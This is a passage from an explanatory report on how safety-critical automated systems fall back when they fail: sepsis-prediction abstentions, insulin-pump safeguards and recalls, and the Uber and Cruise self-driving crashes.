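At Michigan, the rule left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable Epic score. That figure is not comparable with COMPOSER's 1.1%, because Shashikumar and colleagues excluded everyone who developed sepsis before COMPOSER's first prediction, which came two hours into an emergency visit or four hours into an intensive care stay. COMPOSER's results therefore omit the fastest cases, which are the ones that lacked a usable Epic score at Michigan.

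### A language model for borderline scores

In 2024 the San Diego team added a safeguard for borderline cases that the conformal test lets through. Scores in the new version run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.75 triggers a warning as before. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a large language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for symptoms, which other software uses to rank sepsis against illnesses that resemble it. The nurse gets a warning only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the language model also finds signs of a suspected bacterial infection.

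Shashikumar and colleagues tested this version in the two emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024, on 754 visits, 139 of which involved sepsis. Sensitivity stayed at 70.8%, while the share of warnings that were correct rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER alone to 58.2%, which meant about 70 false alarms for every 100 correct warnings instead of about 300. With 139 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is roughly 63% to 78%, so a moderate loss of sensitivity could have gone undetected.

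Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 of them the patient had a suspected bacterial infection when the warning appeared. Those 31 warnings were wrong about sepsis but may still have been useful. A review by independent clinicians would be more convincing.

Here the fallback for a doubtful prediction is another piece of software. It is quick and works through the night, but it may fail at the same time as the first model, for example when a patient has just arrived and has few test results and hardly any notes. The study measured the accuracy of the warnings but not their effect on patients' health.

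### Patients for whom the model abstains

The emergency department warning appears only when a score passes the threshold, so a nurse who sees no warning can't tell whether the patient's risk is low or COMPOSER has declined to predict. The patient receives ordinary care in both cases, but a nurse who has come to rely on the warnings may assume that no warning means low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

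It is also unclear whether these patients are the sickest, because Shashikumar and colleagues do not report how ill the refused patients were or how many died. COMPOSER declined to predict for septic hours about half as often as for other hours, which suggests that the refused patients are not the sickest. Patients who are getting worse usually have more tests, so their records have fewer gaps. But refusals were more common in intensive care than in the emergency department, although intensive care patients are generally more ill. Someone rushed in unconscious may have almost no results, and a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may have a complete record that still looks unusual.

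A pilot could test whether patients fare worse when the model declines to predict. It would record every refusal, how long it lasted, and what happened to the patient. Researchers could then compare deaths and organ failure in patients with and without refusals who were of similar age and arrived at similar times. They should look separately at patients for whom the model declined to predict for several hours in a row, since a single missed hour is probably harmless for most people.

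Calling a doctor after every refusal would produce too many calls. If 4% of patient-hours in an intensive care unit were septic, and COMPOSER refused to predict in 13% of those and 26% of the others, a unit with 20 occupied beds would have about 122 refusals a day, only two or three of them in septic hours. The doctors would soon ignore the calls, just as a referral for every poor photograph would overwhelm Thailand's eye specialists.

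Shashikumar and colleagues suggest sorting refusals by how much data is missing and by whether the hidden risk score is high or low. If the main problem is missing data, the screen could list the missing tests, and the nurse could check the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure while waiting for them. If the record is complete but unusual, more tests may not help, and a doctor should see the patient, especially if the score is high. Such patients are probably few enough for this to be practical. Follow-up is needed more in the emergency department, where a patient in a crowded waiting room may go unchecked for hours, than in intensive care, where a nurse is usually close by.

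A sudden rise in refusals across a whole department is more likely to be caused by a technical fault than by a change in the patients. Shashikumar and colleagues propose using weekly or monthly refusal rates to trigger a review of the model, which suits gradual drift. Boussina and colleagues also tracked the typical value of every input and checked the model's accuracy every two weeks. A broken laboratory feed needs a much faster response, because it could stop COMPOSER from making predictions for most of the department within hours. The hospital therefore needs an hourly count of refusals, an alarm for when the count passes a set limit, and a named person on each shift who will tell the nurses to go back to checking every patient themselves.

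## Automated insulin delivery: falling back to a safe setting

When COMPOSER returns no prediction, nurses and doctors are still looking after the patient. An automated insulin system changes the dose itself, often while its user is asleep, so its safe state has to keep delivering insulin.

### How the loop works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. Software on the pump or a phone, called the controller, predicts where glucose is heading and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers under the skin. The cycle repeats with the next reading. The controller in one current pump predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*.

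The controller mainly adjusts the basal rate, the slow supply of insulin that the body needs even without food. In a hybrid system, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains, the user still has to program a larger dose for each meal. A fully closed loop does not require this. The target glucose range in trials is usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

Too much insulin is the more urgent danger. Within hours, glucose can fall low enough to cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death, and someone who is asleep may not notice the early symptoms. With too little insulin, glucose rises and the body burns fat instead of glucose, which releases acids called ketones. Their build-up, diabetic ketoacidosis, takes longer to develop but can also be fatal. Pump users are especially at risk of it because they take only fast-acting insulin and have no long-acting dose in reserve.

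Stopping the pump doesn't undo an overdose either. Fast-acting insulin has its strongest effect after about 90 minutes and can keep working for up to eight hours, according to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016). Some experimental systems can counter an overdose with a second pump that delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The user might load the wrong hormone, so Blauw and colleagues want each hormone's cartridge to fit only its own pump.

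### The safeguards, from sensor to user

Blauw and colleagues reviewed the safety literature before any such system was on sale, and some of them worked for companies developing one. Their recommendations are design advice, but they cover most of the safeguards a pilot would need to test.

The system first has to check the sensor. In the comparisons that Blauw and colleagues cite, average sensor errors ranged from about 11% to 20%. They consider errors of around 12% acceptable, but occasional large errors are dangerous. One check is a fingertip blood test with a meter. Under the home-trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, participants do this before breakfast and the evening meal. They recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 54 mg/dL above the meter, a rule the researchers derived from computer simulations. But meter readings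 can be wrong too, and recalibrating a good sensor to a bad reading makes it less accurate. Blauw and colleagues therefore recommend a second or third blood test when the sensor and meter disagree. Another option is to wear two sensors and compare their readings.

A separate safety layer checks every dose the controller calculates, and reduces or blocks unsafe ones. It also enforces a maximum dose for each period, based on the person's own settings. This cap works even if nobody knows why the controller's dose was too high.

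The system also has to account for insulin that is still active. Otherwise, a controller that gave a dose and detected no change in glucose five minutes later would give another. To track active insulin, the system needs the pump to report what it has delivered. If the pump stops reporting reliably, Blauw and colleagues want the system to leave automatic mode.

The pump suspends insulin when glucose is low or likely to become low. In the home-trial protocol, it does so at a reading of 77 mg/dL or below, or when glucose is falling rapidly.

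Readings can also stop arriving, for example when the patient's body blocks the radio signal. A controller can manage without a few readings, but it should not keep adjusting doses without them for long. Blauw and colleagues suggest a limit of 10 to 20 minutes, and the home-trial protocol allows 30. After that, the pump returns to a preset basal rate suited to the patient. This timed fallback keeps delivering insulin without needing a sensor or a prediction.

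Blauw and colleagues prefer an immediate stop only when the main processor fails, in which case a second "safety processor" should halt the pump and sound an alarm. This is probably right, since a corrupted processor can't be trusted to deliver even the preset rate, but it works only if the alarm wakes the user.

Alarms are for faults that the system can't solve by itself. To limit alert fatigue, Blauw and colleagues want few alarms, and only ones that require the user to act. They also don't want safety to depend on a relative watching a phone in another house. The last safeguard is manual control, and a user who has to take over must be able to see that automatic mode is off and how much insulin the pump has recently delivered.

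The preset rate is safer than nothing, but it has the ordinary risks of pump treatment. The medical news site MDedge reports that in one home trial, an adult had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) after a low battery had disabled the automatic system, and an adolescent had two while the system was off. All three happened on conventional pump treatment. These episodes are a reason to count what happens during the fallback in the system's safety record, although they do not show that the change of mode caused the harm.

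### A sensor that reads too high

Suppose a man is asleep with a true glucose of 110 mg/dL (all numbers here are invented). His preset rate of one unit of insulin an hour keeps it there, and each extra unit would lower it by 40 mg/dL over the next few hours. The controller's target is 110 mg/dL. It recalculates every five minutes and can add at most one extra unit an hour. His sensor then starts to read 80 mg/dL too high.

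When the sensor reads 190, the controller calculates that the participant needs two extra units of insulin. This insulin lowers his true glucose to 30, which could cause a seizure, but the sensor then shows 110, the target.

Accounting for active insulin limits the error to two units in total. Without it, the controller could request two more units every five minutes, or 24 in the first hour. The cap spreads the two units over two hours, which leaves more time to discover the fault, but the man still receives both.

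Suspension doesn't help, because it relies on the same sensor. The reading would reach 77 only if his true glucose were –3, which is impossible. The rule about rapid falls probably wouldn't apply either, since a drop of 80 over several hours is gradual. The low-glucose alarm doesn't sound, and the time limit on missing data never runs out because the readings keep arriving.

How the fault starts determines whether anything catches it in time. If the reading jumps from 110 to 190 in five minutes, a simple check can reject it, because glucose doesn't rise that fast in a sleeping person. The system then treats the sensor as missing, returns after 20 minutes to one unit an hour, and sounds an alarm. The man's glucose stays near 110. But if the sensor drifts upwards by 20 mg/dL an hour for four hours, no single change is large enough to reject. The controller adds half a unit an hour, well under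 the cap.

| Safeguard | Sudden jump of 80 mg/dL | Drift of 80 mg/dL over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check for implausible jumps | Catches it | Misses it |
| Dose cap | Slows the overdose if the jump gets past the check | Has no effect |
| Account of active insulin | Limits the overdose to two units if the jump gets past the check | Limits the overdose to two units |
| Suspension for low glucose | Does not start | Does not start |
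| Time limit on missing data | Starts when the check rejects the readings | Does not start |
| Preset rate | Takes over after 20 minutes | Takes over only if something else reveals the fault |
| Alarm | Sounds when the preset rate takes over | Silent |
| Fingertip test or second sensor | Catches it | Catches it, perhaps hours later |

Only an independent measurement reveals the drift. If the man wore a second sensor and the system compared the two using the same 54 mg/dL limit as the protocol's fingertip test, it would detect the fault after about two hours and 40 minutes, when he would have received about 1.35 extra units of insulin. If the pump then returned to the preset rate, his glucose would still fall to about 56 mg/dL. Pausing insulin for 80 minutes would cancel the excess, but his glucose would dip first because the extra insulin was already working. A fingertip test at breakfast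 would also reveal the fault, but only after he had spent much of the night with low glucose.

Several of the eight safeguards use the same reading and fail together when it is wrong, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In a pilot, researchers should therefore test each safeguard with a false reading as well as a missing one.

The example also shows why the time limit is short. A controller stuck at the cap for 20 minutes would give a third of a unit too much insulin, enough to lower glucose by about 13 mg/dL. In an hour it would give a full unit too much, enough to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL.

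### From simulated patients to people's homes

Researchers can run a test like this in a computer simulation before trying it with participants. The simulator uses equations for how food and insulin affect glucose, and its virtual patients vary in how strongly they respond. Researchers can give a hundred of them a faulty sensor, count the overdoses, then change the cap on insulin delivery and simulate the same night again.

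Blauw and colleagues cite a simulation of 100 virtual patients and a clinical trial with 12 adolescents, both of which linked unannounced exercise to low glucose. Both groups of researchers concluded that users would have to announce exercise well in advance, because insulin acts too slowly for the controller to react in time. The matching glucose results are some evidence that the simulator modelled exercise realistically, but a simulation contains only the faults that someone thought to include. Researchers can simulate a drifting sensor's effect on a patient, but they need other data to estimate how many such sensors a factory will produce.

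Testing then moves to people, at first with staff close by. El Khatib (2016) describes the settings of earlier trials, which lasted from 40 hours to 12 weeks. In one, adults spent the nights in a hotel and study staff monitored them in person during the day. Children used the systems at diabetes camps. In other trials, participants lived at home without supervision, and in two of three such studies they used the automated system for seven days.

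Each step from hospital to hotel to home removes some of the help. In a hospital, a nurse can treat low glucose within minutes. At home, the fallback may be an alarm and one sleepy person. A hotel trial can therefore look safe because the staff spot problems well. Before sending participants home, researchers should count how often staff stepped in and ask whether the user would have woken up and responded correctly.

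### The trial of the first American hybrid system

On 28 September 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G for people aged 14 and over (*Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*). It was the first hybrid closed-loop system on the US market. The main evidence came from a trial conducted under US rules for investigational devices, which Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues (2016) reported in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System*. One of the researchers worked for Medtronic.

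The trial enrolled 124 people aged 14 to 75 at nine centres in the United States and one in Israel. According to the text republished by Diabetes Research Connection, participants first spent two weeks learning to use the devices without automation. They then began a three-month study period. For the first six days of that period, the system collected data for the controller. Participants also stayed in a hotel for six days, where staff took frequent blood samples on one day to check the sensor. The sensor's average error was 10.3%.

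Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis in 12,389 patient-days. Participants resolved all 28 device-related adverse events at home. Medicine Matters' *Hyperglycaemia most frequent issue with artificial pancreas use* (2016) reports that most of these events were episodes of high glucose. The share of readings in the target range rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, and HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past two to three months, fell from 7.4% to 6.9%.

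The safety record covers less automatic use than it appears to. The total is 100 days per person, so it probably includes the two-week introduction, when automatic mode was off. Excluding those two weeks and the time people later spent outside automatic mode leaves roughly 9,300 days of automatic dosing, or about 25 years of use by one person. That is too little to say much about rare harms (the section on breast screening in Sweden explains the statistics).

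The trial also had no control group. Participants had extra training and regular visits, and knew that researchers were looking at their glucose, any of which might have improved their results. Bergenstal and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in HbA1c may be due to taking part. They also list as limitations the short duration and the choice of relatively healthy people whose diabetes was already well controlled. The review *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* makes the same point about efficacy. Even so, the next version of Medtronic's algorithm went through another single-group trial, described in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*.

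The FDA dealt with one known danger, which a cap or an alarm would not have removed, by restricting who should use the device. Its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* includes a boxed warning against using the 670G in children under seven or in anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day, the minimum at which the device operates safely.

### How often the systems left automatic mode

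The typical participant in the 2016 trial spent 87.2% of the time in automatic mode and about three hours a day outside it. The six days of data collection may account for part of the time outside it. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports a similar trial with 105 children aged 7 to 13, who spent 81% of the time in automatic mode and about four and a half hours a day outside it. *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a later comparison in which the 670G's successor produced fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer than the 670G did.

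These percentages don't show how many times a system left automatic mode. Three hours a day outside automatic mode could be one long gap in the afternoon or a dozen 15-minute interruptions, some at night. Frequent interruptions would tire users and might lead them to ignore the alarms or stop using automatic mode. A long gap is a better test of whether the preset rate is right. A pilot should therefore record the time, cause and length of every exit, what the user did, and what happened to glucose in the following eight hours, while the earlier insulin could still be working.

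### Fully automatic and neural-network controllers

In more recent trials, users have not had to announce meals. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a randomised trial with 24 people aged 13 to 19 whose average glucose was above target. Each used the CamAPS HX system for eight weeks and their usual pump treatment for another eight. CamAPS HX needs no carbohydrate counts or mealtime doses. Users can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make it dose more or less strongly, but the researchers told participants not to do so routinely.

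If a system doesn't need meal announcements, users can't cause an error by forgetting one. But the controller can detect a meal only when glucose is already rising, and the insulin it gives then takes about 90 minutes to reach full effect. It has to lower glucose without giving so much insulin that glucose later falls too low, so tracking active insulin is more important than in a hybrid system. "Ease Off" is a useful human override here, because the user may know that a football match is about to start.

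*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, summarises another pilot, of a system called AIDANET that replaced a conventional dosing algorithm with a small neural network. Six adults used it for a week and their own commercial hybrid systems for another week. Without meal announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, or about 23 minutes a day. A one-week trial with six people can show that a system can work, but it is too small and short to show that the system is safe.

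The safety argument depends mostly on how closely the network copies the original algorithm. Of its small automatic doses, 99% were within 0.032 units of what the original would have given. An error of that size would change the sleeping man's glucose by little more than 1 mg/dL. But if the network dosed every five minutes and always gave 0.032 units too much, the excess over an hour would be 0.38 units, enough to lower his glucose by 15 mg/dL. At that rate of dosing, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day, so the size of the largest errors matters more than the 99% figure.

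The network never deviated from the original when glucose was below 70. This offers limited reassurance, because a controller should be giving little or no insulin at that level anyway. The dose that causes a low usually comes an hour or two earlier, when glucose is still normal or high.

The dose cap, the tracking of active insulin and the suspension rule should also run in conventional software separate from the network, like the safety layer that Blauw and colleagues propose. Engineers can then test each safeguard individually, and the safeguards will keep working if the network responds strangely to unfamiliar input. Agreement with the old algorithm on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the network would respond to a drifting sensor.

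### Safeguards that stopped the insulin

Some of the most serious faults in products on sale have been in their safeguards. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin line. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

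Suspending delivery deprives the user of no insulin if the line is really blocked, because none was getting through, but after a false alarm the suspension causes harm and lasts until the user wakes. One remedy might be a timed retry, in which the pump tests the line with a small dose after a few minutes and resumes delivery if the insulin flows. Designers would first have to make sure that a real blockage could not clear and release all the trapped insulin at once.

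The preset rate worked better as a response to an earlier Tandem fault. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), one software version miscalculated the glucose trend when the reading before or after a gap in the sensor data was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told customers to switch off automatic dosing immediately and continue on their programmed profile, so they would still receive insulin.

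A fault can also come from software that doesn't calculate doses, and a team that tests only the controller would miss it. In 2024 a Tandem phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The recall covered 85,863 devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*.

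Insulin can also fail to reach the body without setting off an alarm. In 2026 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod patch pump, announced that some pods might have a small tear in the tube just above the skin, so insulin could leak out while the pump kept pumping normally. About 7 million pods were affected, and there were 24 reports of serious events. The system's estimate of active insulin makes this fault worse, because it includes insulin that never entered the body and may cause the system to hold back the next dose.

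Software can look for such failures by checking whether glucose responds to insulin as expected. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* reports a test of one algorithm on data from ten infusion sets (the tube and needle assembly) at a diabetes camp. The algorithm detected both sets that failed and gave 0.32 false alarms a day. Users should change a set every three days, so this rate works out to about one false alarm per set. Two failures are too few to estimate how often the algorithm would miss one.

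### The Abbott sensors

On 24 November 2025 the sensor manufacturer Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. It had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events potentially associated with the fault, 57 of them in the United States. It had also received reports of seven deaths, all in other countries. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category.

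The figures combine people who used automated systems with people who chose their own doses. Both can err in the same direction, since a person may respond to a low reading by eating sugar or skipping insulin, and an automated system may respond by suspending delivery.

If the sleeping man's sensor instead read 80 mg/dL too low, the pump would suspend insulin whenever his true glucose was 157 or below, and the controller would aim to hold him at 190, which is too high but not an emergency. If the sensor gave a low reading whatever his glucose was, the pump would keep the insulin off, and the suspension meant to protect him from an overdose could cause ketoacidosis. Limiting how long the pump can suspend insulin without a fingertip test would reduce this risk, but the limit would have to be short enough to prevent ketoacidosis and long enough to treat a real low.

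A trial can miss this kind of fault because it tests only the sensors its participants wear. The adolescents in the CamAPS HX trial used the Libre 3, but even a perfect result would not have shown whether sensors made later on a faulty production line were safe. The fault was also too rare for a small trial to detect reliably. At most about 1.5 million of the affected American sensors had been used by November 2025, so the 57 reports correspond to roughly one severe event per 26,000 sensors. Participants in a trial as long as the one in 2016 would have used fewer than 900 such sensors, wearing each for two weeks, and the chance of seeing even one severe event would have been about 3%. Some severe events probably went unreported, but not enough to make a trial of 124 people a good way to find them.

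Factory checks are a better place to look. Fierce Biotech's *FDA demands better response from Abbott over Libre inspection violations* reports that an FDA inspection in October 2025 found weaknesses in them. In a January 2026 warning letter, the agency said Abbott had not given outside manufacturers specific accuracy requirements, and called its plans for monitoring and testing inadequate. Abbott said it was working to address the findings. The findings do not by themselves show that these weaknesses caused the low readings. Abbott says internal testing identified the fault, but hundreds of people had already reported severe events by the time it told customers.

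Patients are also less likely than participants in the older trials to catch a bad sensor. The FDA notes that the Libre 3 is meant to replace fingertip tests for most treatment decisions. Abbott advises patients to use a blood meter when the reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations, but a person whose glucose is rising may feel normal for hours. The home-trial protocol called for a fingertip test twice a day, whether or not participants felt ill.

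A newer device may restore part of that independent check. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor that continuously measures both glucose and ketones. Rising ketones could show that someone needs insulin even when the glucose reading is falsely low. Ketone readings would not reveal an insulin overdose, and a manufacturing fault might affect both measurements because they come from one device. Before relying on ketone readings as a safeguard, pump designers should test whether those readings stay accurate when the glucose readings are wrong.

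## Self-driving road tests: two crashes in which the safeguards failed

Both cases were engineering tests on public roads, and the women who were hit had not agreed to take part. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise already had permits to sell driverless rides, so its case was a test only in a loose sense. Both crashes are useful here because official or commissioned investigators recorded how the safeguards failed, often to a fraction of a second.

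### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the first crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 45 mph on a lit road when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk.

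| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
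| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

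The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from how objects in the new class usually move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, however the software classified her.

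The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Yet Uber knew that people crossed this way. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators said they routinely encountered them on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In effect, the company relied on the operator to handle a foreseeable hazard.

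### Suppressing the brakes to avoid false alarms

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

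Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless, extreme manoeuvres. A false sepsis alarm takes up some of a nurse's time, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end collisions to needless braking, but they show why a developer might worry about it. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

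If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision. When it would not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. This rule is harder to defend than the previous one, because a slower impact is less likely to kill.

The suppression probably mattered less than the earlier errors. Uber had capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, a car that began braking within these limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. To avoid hitting her, the software needed to use the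 four seconds in which it had repeatedly discarded her path.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

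Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own system switched on, varying the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the factory system could respond to pedestrians (43 mph). But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

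Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who recorded events on a tablet. The company said the change allowed it to run more test cars. But the remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone.

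On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

A camera inside the car recorded all this, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These violations should have prompted regular checks of everyone else, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

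### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department and no manager responsible only for the risks of road testing. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

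Naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause is accurate but could mislead a designer. A different operator would still have been alone in the car with a phone, the same software and the same disabled automatic braking. The contributing factors are more useful for planning a pilot, because an organisation can change them before anyone gets hurt.

Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had also removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and set priorities between the two braking systems, which resolved the incompatibility that had justified disabling Volvo's brakes. Uber also put a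 second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

When Uber simulated the crash using its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the woman. Engineers who already know what went wrong should be able to pass that test, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. False alarms might be more common and more dangerous at 45 mph.

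### San Francisco: the car that pulled over

Cruise's car had no one inside. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in its lane, to avoid hitting her. It started 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent said a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, however, and Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should have treated a collision so close by as a warning. This standard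 is reasonable for a car with sensors facing in all directions.

There is less dispute about what happened next. The left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping for good.

The car was carrying out a programmed safe manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after many others. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, because a car stopped in the road can block traffic or an ambulance.

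The software wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, so it started to pull the car over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent traced this error to an inaccurate record of the woman's position just before and during the collision. She was low on the ground and close to the car, and Koopman notes that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view there.

A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the mistake about the side impact.

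Classification, which was important in Tempe, did not affect how Cruise's software chose its response to the collision, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This sensible precaution could not help when the software had the person's position wrong.

A different measurement ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software detected the mismatch and stopped the car, still without detecting that someone was underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the fingertip test for a faulty glucose sensor, the check worked because it did not depend on the incorrect information.

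### Testing a safe state with false information

Cruise's car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name overstates how safe this state is, because the industry definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Whether a particular stop is safe depends on what is around and under the car, and the software may be wrong about that after a collision.

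A developer therefore has to test the manoeuvre with false inputs, as with an insulin pump's safeguards. On a closed track, engineers could put a dummy under the front of the car, tell the software that the dummy is beside the car, and check whether the car moves. They could repeat the test with the dummy missing from the software's record, and again with the lane edge in the wrong place. They should also combine faults. In San Francisco a wrong position and a wrong map occurred together, and software that copes with each fault alone may fail when both are present.

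Ordinary driving is a poor substitute for such tests. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the roughly five million miles its cars had driven before the crash would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of producing even one such collision.

The test should also require the car to have positive evidence that the space around and under it is clear before it moves after a collision, and to stay still if a pedestrian it was tracking moments earlier has disappeared from its records. Suppose the software is right 99 times out of 100 when it registers, after a collision, that nobody is under the car. Always waiting for a person to check would briefly block a lane in the 99 cases where the car could have moved safely, but would prevent it from dragging someone in the other case.

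Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said the updated version would have kept the car still in this crash. Stopping is not always safe either, so engineers would have to test the new response in the same way.

### What a human fallback needs

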